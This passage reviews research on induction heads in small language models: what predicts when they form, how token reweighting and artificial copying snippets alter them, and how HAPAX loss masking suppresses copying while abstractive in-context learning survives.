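In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer GPT-2 models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text rather than on artificial tasks. In separate runs, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 and the context size, the number of tokens the model reads at once, from 4 to 2,048.

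They fitted three straight lines to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the point where the first two meet as the onset. They reported the slope of the second line separately to distinguish a later start from a slower rise.

Larger batches and longer contexts both made induction heads form after fewer updates. With $B$ for the batch size and $C$ for the context size, the onset in updates $U$ and in tokens $N$ was

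$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The second formula follows from the first, since each update uses $BC$ tokens. Induction heads form earlier with a larger context or batch size if time is measured in updates, but later if it is measured in tokens. Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates by about a third but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates by about a quarter and raises the tokens by about 55%.

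The formula fitted 35 models of 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets. Model size made no detectable difference, which fits with Olsson and colleagues' finding that models of very different sizes changed within the same window. In tests on models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in onset. The table compares its predictions with the average onset over three seeds in six settings.

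| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million |

The formula's predictions are accurate enough for an experimenter to decide roughly when to save snapshots, but those for individual settings can be off by more than half. The gains from longer contexts and larger batches also shrink at the top of the range. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context reduced the observed number of updates before formation by about 10%, while the formula predicts 35%. Going from a batch of 128 to one of 512 reduced it by about 16%, while the formula predicts 40%.

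Models whose induction heads formed earlier did not always reach a lower final loss. With the total number of tokens fixed, larger batches made induction heads form earlier, but they lowered the final loss only up to a batch size of 64 and raised it beyond that.

### How much repetition a head needs

Longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs of tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately. They cut the web text into stretches as long as the model's context and chose among them so that a set proportion contained at least one repeated pair, keeping the batch and context sizes the same. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher, but the change in the starting point wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the number of tokens per update determines the start and the rate of repetition determines the slope.

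The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The starting point tended to come earlier with more repetition (a rank correlation of −0.64), and with so few runs, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. When only 30% of the stretches contained a repeated pair, no induction head formed within the billion tokens. Selecting text this way may also change its subject or style, since lists and legal documents contain more repetition than most prose.

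For finer control, they generated text from the pair statistics of real web text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 64. They set two quantities in the second half of each sequence. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence, and reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

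They trained 60 models, one for each combination of values, and found a clear boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that did not. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Models formed heads with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but never with a reliability of 0.1, even at three times the frequency, although the text then contained the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because an induction head that copies the wrong token nine times in ten is little help, however often it gets the chance. The fitted boundary, where the best prefix-matching score at the end of training is predicted to be one half, is

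$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

These thresholds don't seem to carry over to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, a context of 1,024 tokens has an average frequency of about 0.46 and a reliability of about 0.14. The formula would require a reliability of 0.21, but induction heads form anyway. One likely reason is that natural repetition is uneven. A surname may be followed by the same token every time, while "the" rarely is, and a head can learn from the reliable cases. The generated text had the same repetition rate for every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open how realistic that is.

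A third set of models was trained on fully artificial text, which let the team also control whether each token influences the next, whether tokens fall into categories, and how skewed their frequencies are. When repetition was plentiful, categories and skew made no difference. Near the boundary where induction heads stop forming, only text with all three properties, which natural language also has, produced them. When tokens didn't influence their successors, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with very high repetition, but some heads still raised the correct token's score. Why this happens is unresolved.

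### Why longer contexts can both delay and speed up onset

Muşat, Zucchet and their colleagues found that longer contexts delay induction heads, but in web text the heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues explain this by separating three effects of longer contexts. Each update has more tokens to learn from, and the context contains more repeated pairs, both of which help. But the right token is harder to find, because the match is farther from the query and there are more distractors.

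The artificial tasks isolate the third effect. Each sequence has only one question, at the end, so extra pairs add distractors without adding anything to learn from. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer sequence also gives it more predictions to learn from. Longer contexts delay onset in web text too when training is measured in tokens instead of updates, but by much less than in the artificial tasks.

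If this explanation is right, the delay should reappear in web text once the first two effects run out. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this in another series with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, where onset was again later at the longest contexts. They don't know whether the harder search caused this or whether it would happen in other settings.

The studies on artificial data also largely agree on the order of learning. In Muşat and colleagues' model and in Edelman and colleagues' simplified one, the second layer starts learning its part before the first layer learns to look back one token. The order is less clear in full transformers. Edelman and colleagues describe their evidence there as weaker, and in Zucchet and colleagues' recall task the two attention patterns formed at the same time. The experiments on web text don't settle the order, because they tracked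 the finished head and not its parts. They also didn't test whether a simpler rule delays the head. Language models learn which tokens usually follow which before they form induction heads, but this order doesn't show that the earlier rule causes a delay. None of these studies removed that rule from natural text to see whether induction would appear sooner.

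## Giving repeated patterns more or less weight in training

Aoyama and colleagues changed how much repetition the training text contained, but an experimenter can also keep the text as it is and change how much each repeated token counts towards the loss. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) did this in a small language model and could make induction heads form earlier or hardly at all. They derived the weights from measurements of how each token affected the attention heads of a trained model, not by searching for repeats. They present the method as interpretability in reverse, in which the experimenter starts from a desired structure and works out which training data would produce it.

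Their model is a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the original for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and in the next stage two second-layer heads became induction heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) report that most of the rise in prefix-matching scores came between steps 8,500 and 17,500.

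### How much a head responds to a token

The method is based on a measurement from Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*. They call it a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that describes how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field.

To compute one, the experimenter freezes the trained network except for one attention head, then shifts that head's weights slightly at random, many times. The sampling favours shifts that keep the loss low and the weights close to their trained values. For each shift, the experimenter records the change in the average loss and in the loss on one token, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". If the shifts that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on "cat" even more, the head probably helps to predict "cat" there. If they tend to lower the loss on "cat", the head probably works against that prediction.

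Write $\phi$ for the increase in average loss $L$ that a shift causes, $\mu$ for the mean of $\phi$ over all the shifts, and $\ell_{xy}$ for the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. The susceptibility of the head to that token is

$$\chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big] = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the extra weight on the token in the training data and $n\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the shifts may raise the loss. Because of the minus sign, a head that helps to predict a token has a negative susceptibility to it. Baker and colleagues read the signs only after subtracting each head's average, so "negative" means more helpful than that head usually is.

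The second equality makes the method useful for intervening in training, because it means that the covariance, which an experimenter can measure without retraining anything, also gives the rate at which $\mu$ would change if the token were given slightly more weight. If a head helps to predict a token, giving that token more weight makes shifts that worsen the prediction less likely, and $\mu$ falls.

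Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities hardly correlate with how much the loss on a token changes when the head is ablated, so the two methods measure different things.

### From a wanted change to token weights

The susceptibilities of every head to every token form a table called the response matrix. The example below is invented and has two heads and three equally common tokens.

| | Repeated token, the second "cat" | Word ending, "-ify" | Common word, "of" |
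|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 (an induction head) | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| Head 2 | 5 | −1 | −4 |

Both rows combine the same two patterns. The pattern 2, 2, −4 is in both rows, and the pattern −3, 3, 0 is in the row for head 1 and, with its signs flipped, in the row for head 2. These patterns are the matrix's main directions, or principal components. The shared pattern is slightly larger, so it comes first. The second contrasts the two heads and, in the data, contrasts the repeated token with the word ending.

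For small changes in the token weights, $dh$, the matrix predicts the change in each head's $\mu$ (leaving out the constant $n\beta$), and inverting the relation gives the weights for a wanted change:

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest change in weights that has the desired effect. Suppose the experimenter wants head 1 to rely more on its present role and head 2 less, so that $\mu$ falls by 0.6 for head 1 and rises by 0.6 for head 2. The smallest such change adds 0.1 to the weight of the repeated token, subtracts 0.1 from that of the word ending and leaves the weight of "of" unchanged. The effect is $-1 \times 0.1 + 5 \times (-0.1) = -0.6$ for head 1 and $5 \times 0.1 - 1 \times (-0.1) = 0.6$ for head 2. Adding 0.2 to the repeated token and 0.1 to "of" would have the same effect, but the sum of squared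 changes would be 0.05 instead of 0.02.

When the desired change lies along one main direction, as it does here, the token weights lie along the same direction in the data, so there is no need to compute the pseudoinverse. Wang and Murfet used this shortcut in the real model.

### What the second direction separates

The real matrix has one row for each of the 16 heads. Its first direction accounts for 95.8% of the variance and reflects whether the heads as a group favour or oppose a token. The second accounts for only 2.2%, but several findings connect it to the induction circuit. When Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the heads that stood out on the second direction were the two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and the two induction heads. The same kinds of heads stood out in all four seeds.

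The tokens at the negative end of the direction tend to be repeats. For example, in the abstract of a paper about an enzyme, the technical terms get strongly negative scores only from their second appearance onwards. The group's definition of an induction pattern excludes pairs in which the second token follows the first more than 5% of the time in ordinary text.

Word endings, which include short words like "the" as well as fragments like "-ical", are at the positive end. A token's score therefore measures where it lies between a repeat and a word ending, and a token can score low partly because it is unlike a word ending. For the heads, the direction also measures a balance between the induction circuit, which promotes the repeated continuation, and the rest of the model, which tends to oppose it. Using this direction to choose token weights therefore affects more than repetition.

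### Four weightings

Wang and Murfet scored every token in about 4,000 steps' worth of training text, using the finished original model. They then trained new models on that text, passing over it about five times, for around 20,000 steps. A token with score $z$ on the second direction received the weight

$$w(z) = \begin{cases} a & z < -2 \\ 1 + (a-1)\,\dfrac{-z}{2} & -2 \le z \le 0 \\ 1 & z > 0 \end{cases}$$

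in the training loss, with $a$ equal to 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four seeds for each value. The last column of the table shows how much of the variance in the new models' own response matrices the second direction explains, for one seed each.

| Condition | Weight at score −2 or below | Weight at score −1 | Weight at score 0 or above | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98% |
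| 1x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.96% |
| 2x | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.88% |
| 4x | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.16% |

The model still reads every token in every condition, so the 0x runs are a graded form of loss masking. The scheme also applies only half of the rule, because word endings keep a weight of 1 throughout, whereas the rule would reduce their weight to promote induction. In the invented example, adding 0.1 to the repeated token alone would lower $\mu$ for head 1 by only 0.1 and raise it for head 2 by 0.5.

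### What the weights did to the heads

At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth as large as in the 1x models. At weights 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier, reached higher prefix-matching scores and were more numerous. The 1x models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the 4x models often had three. Wang and Murfet plot the training curves but don't report onset times, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

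This is better evidence than a low score after an attention penalty. The weights act on the loss rather than on attention, and the prefix-matching test uses random tokens, so nothing forces the score down. But the runs stopped at around 20,000 steps, only 2,500 steps after the stage in which the original model finished forming its induction heads. The experiment therefore can't show whether the heads would never form or would have appeared later, for example at step 30,000.

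The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, weaker at weight 0 and stronger at the higher weights. This fits better with the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, in which the first layer gets a strong signal only once the second layer has begun to match, than with the idea that previous-token heads form independently and would survive the loss of induction. Their order of formation alone might suggest the latter, since in the original model they form a stage before the induction heads. Alternatively, the weighting may have removed tokens that train the previous-token heads directly, because the second direction picks out these heads as well as the induction heads.

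The weighting also had side effects in the 0x models, where the heads responded somewhat differently to word endings, word fragments, numbers and left brackets. Wang and Murfet's four conditions include no control that gives the same weights to randomly chosen tokens, so it is hard to say how much of this change comes from ignoring part of the text and how much from losing induction.

Wang and Murfet measured loss on the original, unweighted distribution for one seed of each condition. The 1x model had the lowest loss and the 0x model the highest, as expected if repeats are common and the 0x model can't predict them. The 2x and 4x models also had higher loss than the 1x model, even though their induction heads formed earlier and were stronger. The loss of the 0x and 2x models diverged from the baseline at about the time induction heads normally form, and that of the 4x model diverged sooner.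 Wang and Murfet didn't report the in-context learning score or few-shot accuracy, so it's unclear whether the extra heads improved the use of context beyond copying.

### How far the linear rule holds

The rule is exact only for tiny changes, and multiplying a token's weight by 0 or 4 is not tiny. A second experiment by Wang and Murfet shows how the rule can fail. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. The training examples also fit a simpler rule that only counts brackets, and the models' accuracy averaged 0.31 on strings where counting and nesting give different answers.

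They then added examples meant to make the counting solution more complex, so that the model would be less likely to learn it. Average accuracy rose to 0.50, as they had hoped, but the examples lowered the measured complexity of both solutions, and that of the nesting solution by much more. The examples changed training in the predicted direction, but through an effect that the calculation had not predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the size of the change may be the reason. In the induction experiment, the weights also had the predicted effect on the heads. This is good evidence that the second direction matters for the circuit, but weaker evidence that the theory describes how the weights produced the effect.

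### Adding artificial copying exercises

Experimenters can also write examples of the rule that induction heads follow and mix them into ordinary training text. Sabry and Belz (2025) did this with larger models in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* and tested whether the added examples improved in-context learning.

Each of their snippets has 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens. They compared four training regimes: ordinary text only, text with these forward snippets, text with snippets whose second half repeats the tokens in reverse order, and text with an even mix of both. The probability that a snippet preceded an ordinary example started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training, averaging one snippet for every four examples.

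Sabry and Belz trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, using about 20 tokens per parameter and three seeds. Within each size, every regime had the same number of updates and the same sequence length, so compute was matched and the snippets displaced ordinary text. Each snippet is only 41 tokens long, but the researchers didn't pack snippets tightly, which would have saved compute. If each one took up a full 1,024-token sequence, the snippets filled nearly a fifth of training.

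The paper scored the heads of the finished models for induction on 50,000 sequences of 500 random tokens, each shown twice. At 0.13 billion parameters, the best snippet regime produced five heads with a positive score, against three for ordinary text. At 0.5 billion, the counts were eight and seven. Induction also peaked two or three layers lower in the network with the snippets. The paper calls this "earlier", meaning at a lower layer, and didn't track when the heads formed during training. At 1 billion parameters the result reversed, with 12 heads for ordinary text against six for the best snippet regime. The paper's summary that the snippets reliably increase induction activity therefore holds only for the two smaller sizes.

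The backward snippets did not produce measurable "anti-induction" heads, which would predict the token before the earlier copy of the current token. The scores never rose much above 0.04. However, the test may have missed some because it measures attention to the earlier copy itself. A head that attends to the token before that copy would score zero.

### Stronger signatures without better in-context learning

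All four regimes scored about the same on 14 standard benchmarks, such as multiple-choice science questions with three solved examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the averages ranged from 23.6% to 24.3%. This is weak evidence about induction, because models this small are close to guessing on many of the benchmarks. For instance, they scored 27% to 28% on a benchmark with four options per question and about 50% on one with two.

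The more informative test is a set of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the first item in a list, with ten solved examples each. The table gives average accuracy on these tasks, the percentage by which accuracy fell when Sabry and Belz ablated the strongest induction head in every layer of the trained model, and perplexity on ordinary text.

| Parameters | Measure | Ordinary text | Forward | Backward | Mixed |
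|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Accuracy | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| | Fall after ablation | 22.6% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 19.2% |
| | Perplexity | 21.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 0.5 billion | Accuracy | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| | Fall after ablation | 14.6% | 10.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| | Perplexity | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 billion | Accuracy | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |
| | Fall after ablation | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.9% | 8.7% |
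| | Perplexity | 14.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The snippets didn't help, and at 1 billion parameters they clearly hurt performance, even on extractive tasks, where copying should be most useful. The model trained on ordinary text correctly picked the first of three items 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained with forward snippets.

Sabry and Belz distinguish between a circuit that shows up in measurements and one that the model depends on, which they call load-bearing. Removing induction heads did the most harm to models trained on ordinary text, so they conclude that ordinary training makes a model rely on a few necessary heads, while snippets produce redundant ones. The redundancy is plausible, since Singh and colleagues also saw it in their small network.

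However, the ablations don't explain why the ordinary model did better. At 1 billion parameters it would still score about 16% without the heads, more than any snippet-trained model scored intact. Its advantage must come mostly from something else, and the additional ordinary text is an obvious candidate. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the displaced text may account for some of the effect. In their tests at 0.13 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 21.8 with no forward snippets to 23.9, 26.0 and 31.4 with starting shares of 25%, 50% and 100%. A control that replaced each snippet with 41 random, unrepeated tokens would separate the effect of losing text from the effect of practising copying.

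The ablation results for the smallest models are also very noisy. Removing the same number of random heads from the 0.13-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text improved its accuracy by 17% in relative terms, but this is less than one percentage point because its score was 5.3%.

### The two procedures compared

Patterning takes far more compute than generating snippets. By Wang and Murfet's count, training the small model takes about 15 million forward passes, while scoring the tokens for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, or 500 times as many. They took 1,200 random shifts for each of the 16 heads, and the network has to read all the text again at every shift. They expect the ratio to fall for larger models, because training compute grows with the square of model size while the compute needed to score a single snapshot grows about linearly. To save compute, they also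 suggest training a second model to predict the scores, or weighting tokens only during the short period when the circuit forms. Generating snippets takes almost no compute, but they displace ordinary text, and at matched compute this raised the loss by about 0.17 nats in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest.

The snippets isolate the copying rule better because random tokens have no word endings or other structure. But they are unlike ordinary text, and a head trained on them may not learn when copying is useful. Patterning uses repeats as they occur in ordinary text, but its selection mixes repetition with whatever else lies along the same direction. It can weaken a circuit as well as strengthen it, whereas snippets can only add training on repeats, because the repeats in the ordinary text remain.

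Patterning also requires a trained model that contains the circuit, and someone must first work out which direction of the response matrix corresponds to it. Wang and Murfet could rely on earlier studies that had identified the heads. Their token weights carried over to new random seeds, while the frozen first layers in Singh and colleagues' experiments did not do so reliably. Snippets don't require a trained model, but the rule must be simple enough to write down as examples.

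For induction, that rule is so simple that a program can find repeated pairs in the training text and change their weight without computing susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet didn't compare their scores with such a search, so it isn't clear what the 500-fold increase in computation adds in this case. The largest experiment on blocking induction, at 1 billion parameters, uses the less compute-intensive approach of leaving exact repeats out of the loss.

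## Leaving repeated text out of the loss

In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a loss that left out every token that literal copying could have predicted. They wanted to know whether a model can still learn abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, without the usual burst of induction head formation. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguistic term for words that occur only once in a text. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

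### Two attempts that failed

Before HAPAX, the team tried to suppress the attention pattern itself. They added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average prefix-matching score of all $M$ heads in the model:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{PM}_m$$

In one version, the team measured the scores on repeated random sequences, which they ran through the model alongside the ordinary training text. The model learned to avoid the pattern on the random sequences but kept it on ordinary text, where it continued to copy. When they measured the scores on the training text instead, the scores fell on both kinds of text, but the model could still repeat random sequences. The attention in individual heads had moved one position along, so after "A B C … A", the heads attended to C instead of B.

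Şahin and colleagues don't trace the circuit behind this, but it could work through the residual stream. The previous-token head has written B's identity into the stream at C's position, so a head that attends to C can read B there and raise its probability. The head can find C if C's key encodes the token two places back, A. The prefix-matching score counts only attention to B's position, so it doesn't detect this route. The same may have happened in the models that Aoyama and Wilcox trained with an attention penalty, so the drop in the in-context learning score is a better sign than the prefix-matching score that copying suffered.

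A penalty can also block the mechanism it targets without changing the model's behaviour much. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words, show three of the four possible combinations of endings, and ask for the fourth. A model can answer correctly by combining the definitions, or it can copy an ending from the most similar example. They took a partly trained model with 360 million parameters, picked ten heads that favoured the copied answer, and continued training with a penalty on those heads' attention to the misleading ending.

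The attention fell to nearly zero, but the misleading ending still influenced the model's choice more than the question did, and the model never produced the correct form. The same penalty on ten random heads had no effect. Because the treatment began after the model had learned to copy, it can't show what the model would have learned if the copying route had never formed.

Şahin and colleagues also tried resetting induction heads as they appeared. Whenever a head's prefix-matching score passed 0.3, they replaced its weights with new random ones. A model with 160 million parameters continued to train despite the resets and ended up with about three times as many induction heads as one trained without resets. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past gradients for those heads, training got stuck and the prefix-matching scores of all the heads rose.

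In all these attempts, copying still lowered the loss on ordinary text, so the model kept learning ways to copy. The team therefore changed what the loss rewards.

### The masking rule

HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared together, in the same order, earlier in the context. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the set of left-out positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

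and the loss is the average over all other positions. The model still reads every token. The table applies the rule to "the cat sat on the cat mat".

| Token | Pair it completes | Pair seen before? | What copying would predict | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | the cat | No | Nothing | Yes |
| sat | cat sat | No | Nothing | Yes |
| on | sat on | No | Nothing | Yes |
| the | on the | No | Nothing | Yes |
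| cat | the cat | Yes | cat (right) | No |
| mat | cat mat | No | sat (wrong) | Yes |

The second "the" stays in the loss even though the word has appeared before, because an induction head at "on" has no earlier "on" to match. When a text repeats a passage, the rule excludes every token of the repeat except the first.

The rule removes 31.7% of tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training text. This figure is better read as an upper limit on what copying contributes, because pairs such as "of the" recur in almost any long text and a model can predict them from general knowledge of English. Şahin and colleagues describe it as the share of tokens that induction could have predicted correctly. Wang and colleagues' definition of an induction pattern leaves out such common pairs, whereas HAPAX withholds them from training along with the other repeats.

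### Why the rule trains against copying

The last row of the example suggests that HAPAX may penalize copying. HAPAX removes tokens from the loss when copying would predict them correctly and keeps them when copying would predict them incorrectly, so copying can only increase the loss.

The gradient makes this precise. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the copied token, meaning the one that followed last time. The gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$ when the copied token is right and $p$ when it is wrong. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction. If copying is right in a fraction $r$ of cases, the average gradients are

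$$\text{ordinary training: } p - r, \qquad \text{HAPAX: } p$$

Ordinary training therefore stops changing $p$ when it equals $r$, so a copied token that is right 30% of the time ends up with a probability of about 0.3. Under HAPAX, training always pushes $p$ down, because the loss leaves out every case in which copying was right. Among the cases that remain, a word that has followed "cat" once never follows it again.

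Such a model can reduce its loss by finding the earlier "cat" and then lowering the odds of "sat". If it would otherwise give "sat" a probability of 0.2, ruling that word out and sharing its probability among the rest in proportion lowers the loss on "mat" by $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22 nats. HAPAX therefore rewards heads that still match prefixes but suppress the token that followed the earlier match instead of copying it.

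The trained models fit this account. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token in a repeated random sequence, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. The team measured each head's effect by replacing its output at the last token with its average output over 10,000 texts. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating Wikipedia passages rose early in training, while the model was still learning to predict ordinary text, and then declined.

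The HAPAX model's writing was also less repetitive than the ordinary model's. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded 100 continuations from each and rated 84% of the ordinary model's as not fluent. In the printed examples, the ordinary model falls into loops. The HAPAX model received the middle grade more often.

Şahin and colleagues mostly describe the method as removing the incentive to copy, but at one point they write that it discourages repetition, which is more accurate. Because the method penalises copying, an ability that survives the training provides stronger evidence that it doesn't need copying than if the training had been neutral. But a model that has learned to avoid repeating itself will have an advantage on any test where repeating is wrong, including one of the main tests.

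A neutral version would leave the token after every repeated token out of the loss, whether copying would have been right or wrong. In the example, it would leave out both the second "cat" and "mat". It would also discard far more text, because single tokens repeat much more often than pairs.

### The training runs

The main experiment compares two 1-billion-parameter models that use the design and training settings of Pythia, a public family of language models. Both started from the same random weights and trained on the Pile for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, in contexts of 2,048 tokens. The HAPAX model's loss skipped 13.2 billion of those tokens. Because the loss averages over the remaining tokens, each had about 1.46 times its usual weight.

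A stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, also removes near-repeats from the loss. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their learned representations are very similar (cosine similarity 0.84), so a model could still learn to copy from one to the other. The variant treats two tokens as equal if their cosine similarity in the fully trained ordinary model exceeds 0.3, which on average covers a token's four nearest neighbours. It removes 52.5% of tokens from the loss, many of them unrelated to copying.

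The team measured copying by showing a model 25 random tokens, then the first 24 of them again, and checking whether it produced the 25th. At step 5,000, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A control model, whose loss left out randomly chosen tokens, was right 93.5% of the time, so leaving tokens out of the loss doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to copy.

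The suppression was incomplete, and the gap narrowed later in training. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and 66% below at the end. The stricter variant ended 89% below.

The main comparison uses one seed. The 2026 version of the paper adds two pairs of models, trained for 18,000 steps on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. The table shows how many of the 128 attention heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8.

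| Run | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 12 | 1 |
| Second seed | 8 | 1 |
| Third seed | 9 | 2 |

In the ordinary models, strong induction heads spiked early and then mostly declined. The few in the HAPAX models grew gradually, over about 1,800 steps in the main run. The suppression of strong induction heads is the paper's best supported result, because the difference was large in all three seeds.

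### Abstractive tasks and the target-excluded test

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested the finished models on 34 abstractive tasks, 26 from earlier research on function vectors and 8 that ask for the English translation of a single word. Each prompt contained five solved examples. Averaged over the tasks, the ordinary model scored 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. The team also compared the models on each task with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that only one model got right. The HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a significant difference.

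Some of these tasks have very few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. One task, which asks what instrument a person plays, has only four labels. If the labels were equally common, the correct one would be among the five examples in $1-(3/4)^5$, or 76%, of prompts. A model that ignored the question and copied a random label from the examples would be right a quarter of the time, even though the task is nominally abstractive.

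Şahin and colleagues repeated the tests with examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the question. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%. The HAPAX model now did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly. They conclude that part of the ordinary model's score in the standard test came from copying labels.

This seems right, but the second test has the opposite bias. When the answer is never among the examples, a model that avoids repeating earlier labels has fewer wrong answers to choose from. The effect is largest with two labels, because the examples then all show the wrong one and the other is always correct. The HAPAX model's gain in the second test can therefore come from its learned tendency to avoid repetition, even if it is no better at the task itself.

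The team trained its larger models, which have 2.8 billion parameters, for 25,000 steps on 52.4 billion tokens. That is close to the 56 billion tokens the team cites as the best use of compute at that size. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent at step 24,900.

| Tasks | Standard, ordinary | Standard, HAPAX | Answer excluded, ordinary | Answer excluded, HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
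| Letter-level rules (8) | 25.1 | 30.0 | 23.2 | 34.8 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 36.1 | 41.8 | 36.1 | 41.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 21.4 | 24.9 | 16.5 | 28.3 |
| Translation (8) | 9.6 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 41.2 | 23.2 | 12.7 | 55.6 |
| All (34) | 23.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

Scores on the three classification tasks differ greatly between the tests. On the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, the HAPAX model scored 28.8% in the standard test, worse than chance, and 86.7% when the answer could not be among the examples. It had evidently learned to give answers other than those in the examples. The ordinary model's score fell from 61.9% to 20.6%. Neither model's average on these tasks is a good measure of how well it understands the passages.

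Translation and word forms are the fairest comparison because their answers hardly ever recur among the examples. The two tests therefore give nearly identical scores, and neither bias can matter much. The HAPAX model was ahead by about four points on translation and six on word forms. It put 71% of present-tense verbs into the past tense correctly, against 68%, a difference within the margin of error. It formed 83% of plurals correctly, against 71%. These results support the claim that a model can learn abstractive tasks with far fewer induction heads.

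At 1 billion parameters, the stricter variant did worse than the ordinary model on most tasks with significant differences in the standard test, beating it on 7 of 24. When the team excluded the answer, it did better on 16 of 26. It could hardly copy at all, but still named the right capital 29% of the time. With the answer excluded, it translated 14% of Spanish words correctly, compared with 7% for the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the threshold mostly matches tokens of the same language, so pairs of words from different languages stay in the loss and make up more of what the model learns from. The team did not train this variant at 2.8 billion parameters.

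The timing of the abstractive abilities counts against the developmental claim that induction heads help those abilities form. In the two additional seeds, the ordinary model's in-context learning score peaked at step 1,600, while its accuracy with excluded answers stayed below 3% until step 3,000. That order fits the claim, but the HAPAX model's accuracy started to rise at about the same step and followed a similar curve, although that model had skipped the abrupt change.

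A small amount of induction may still be enough to get later abilities started. The experiment can't rule out this weaker form of the claim because it never reduced induction to zero. The HAPAX models had one or two strong prefix-matching heads, and in the main run these formed before abstractive accuracy began to rise. The stricter variant came closer to eliminating induction and did worse on most tasks, but it had also lost more than half of its training signal.

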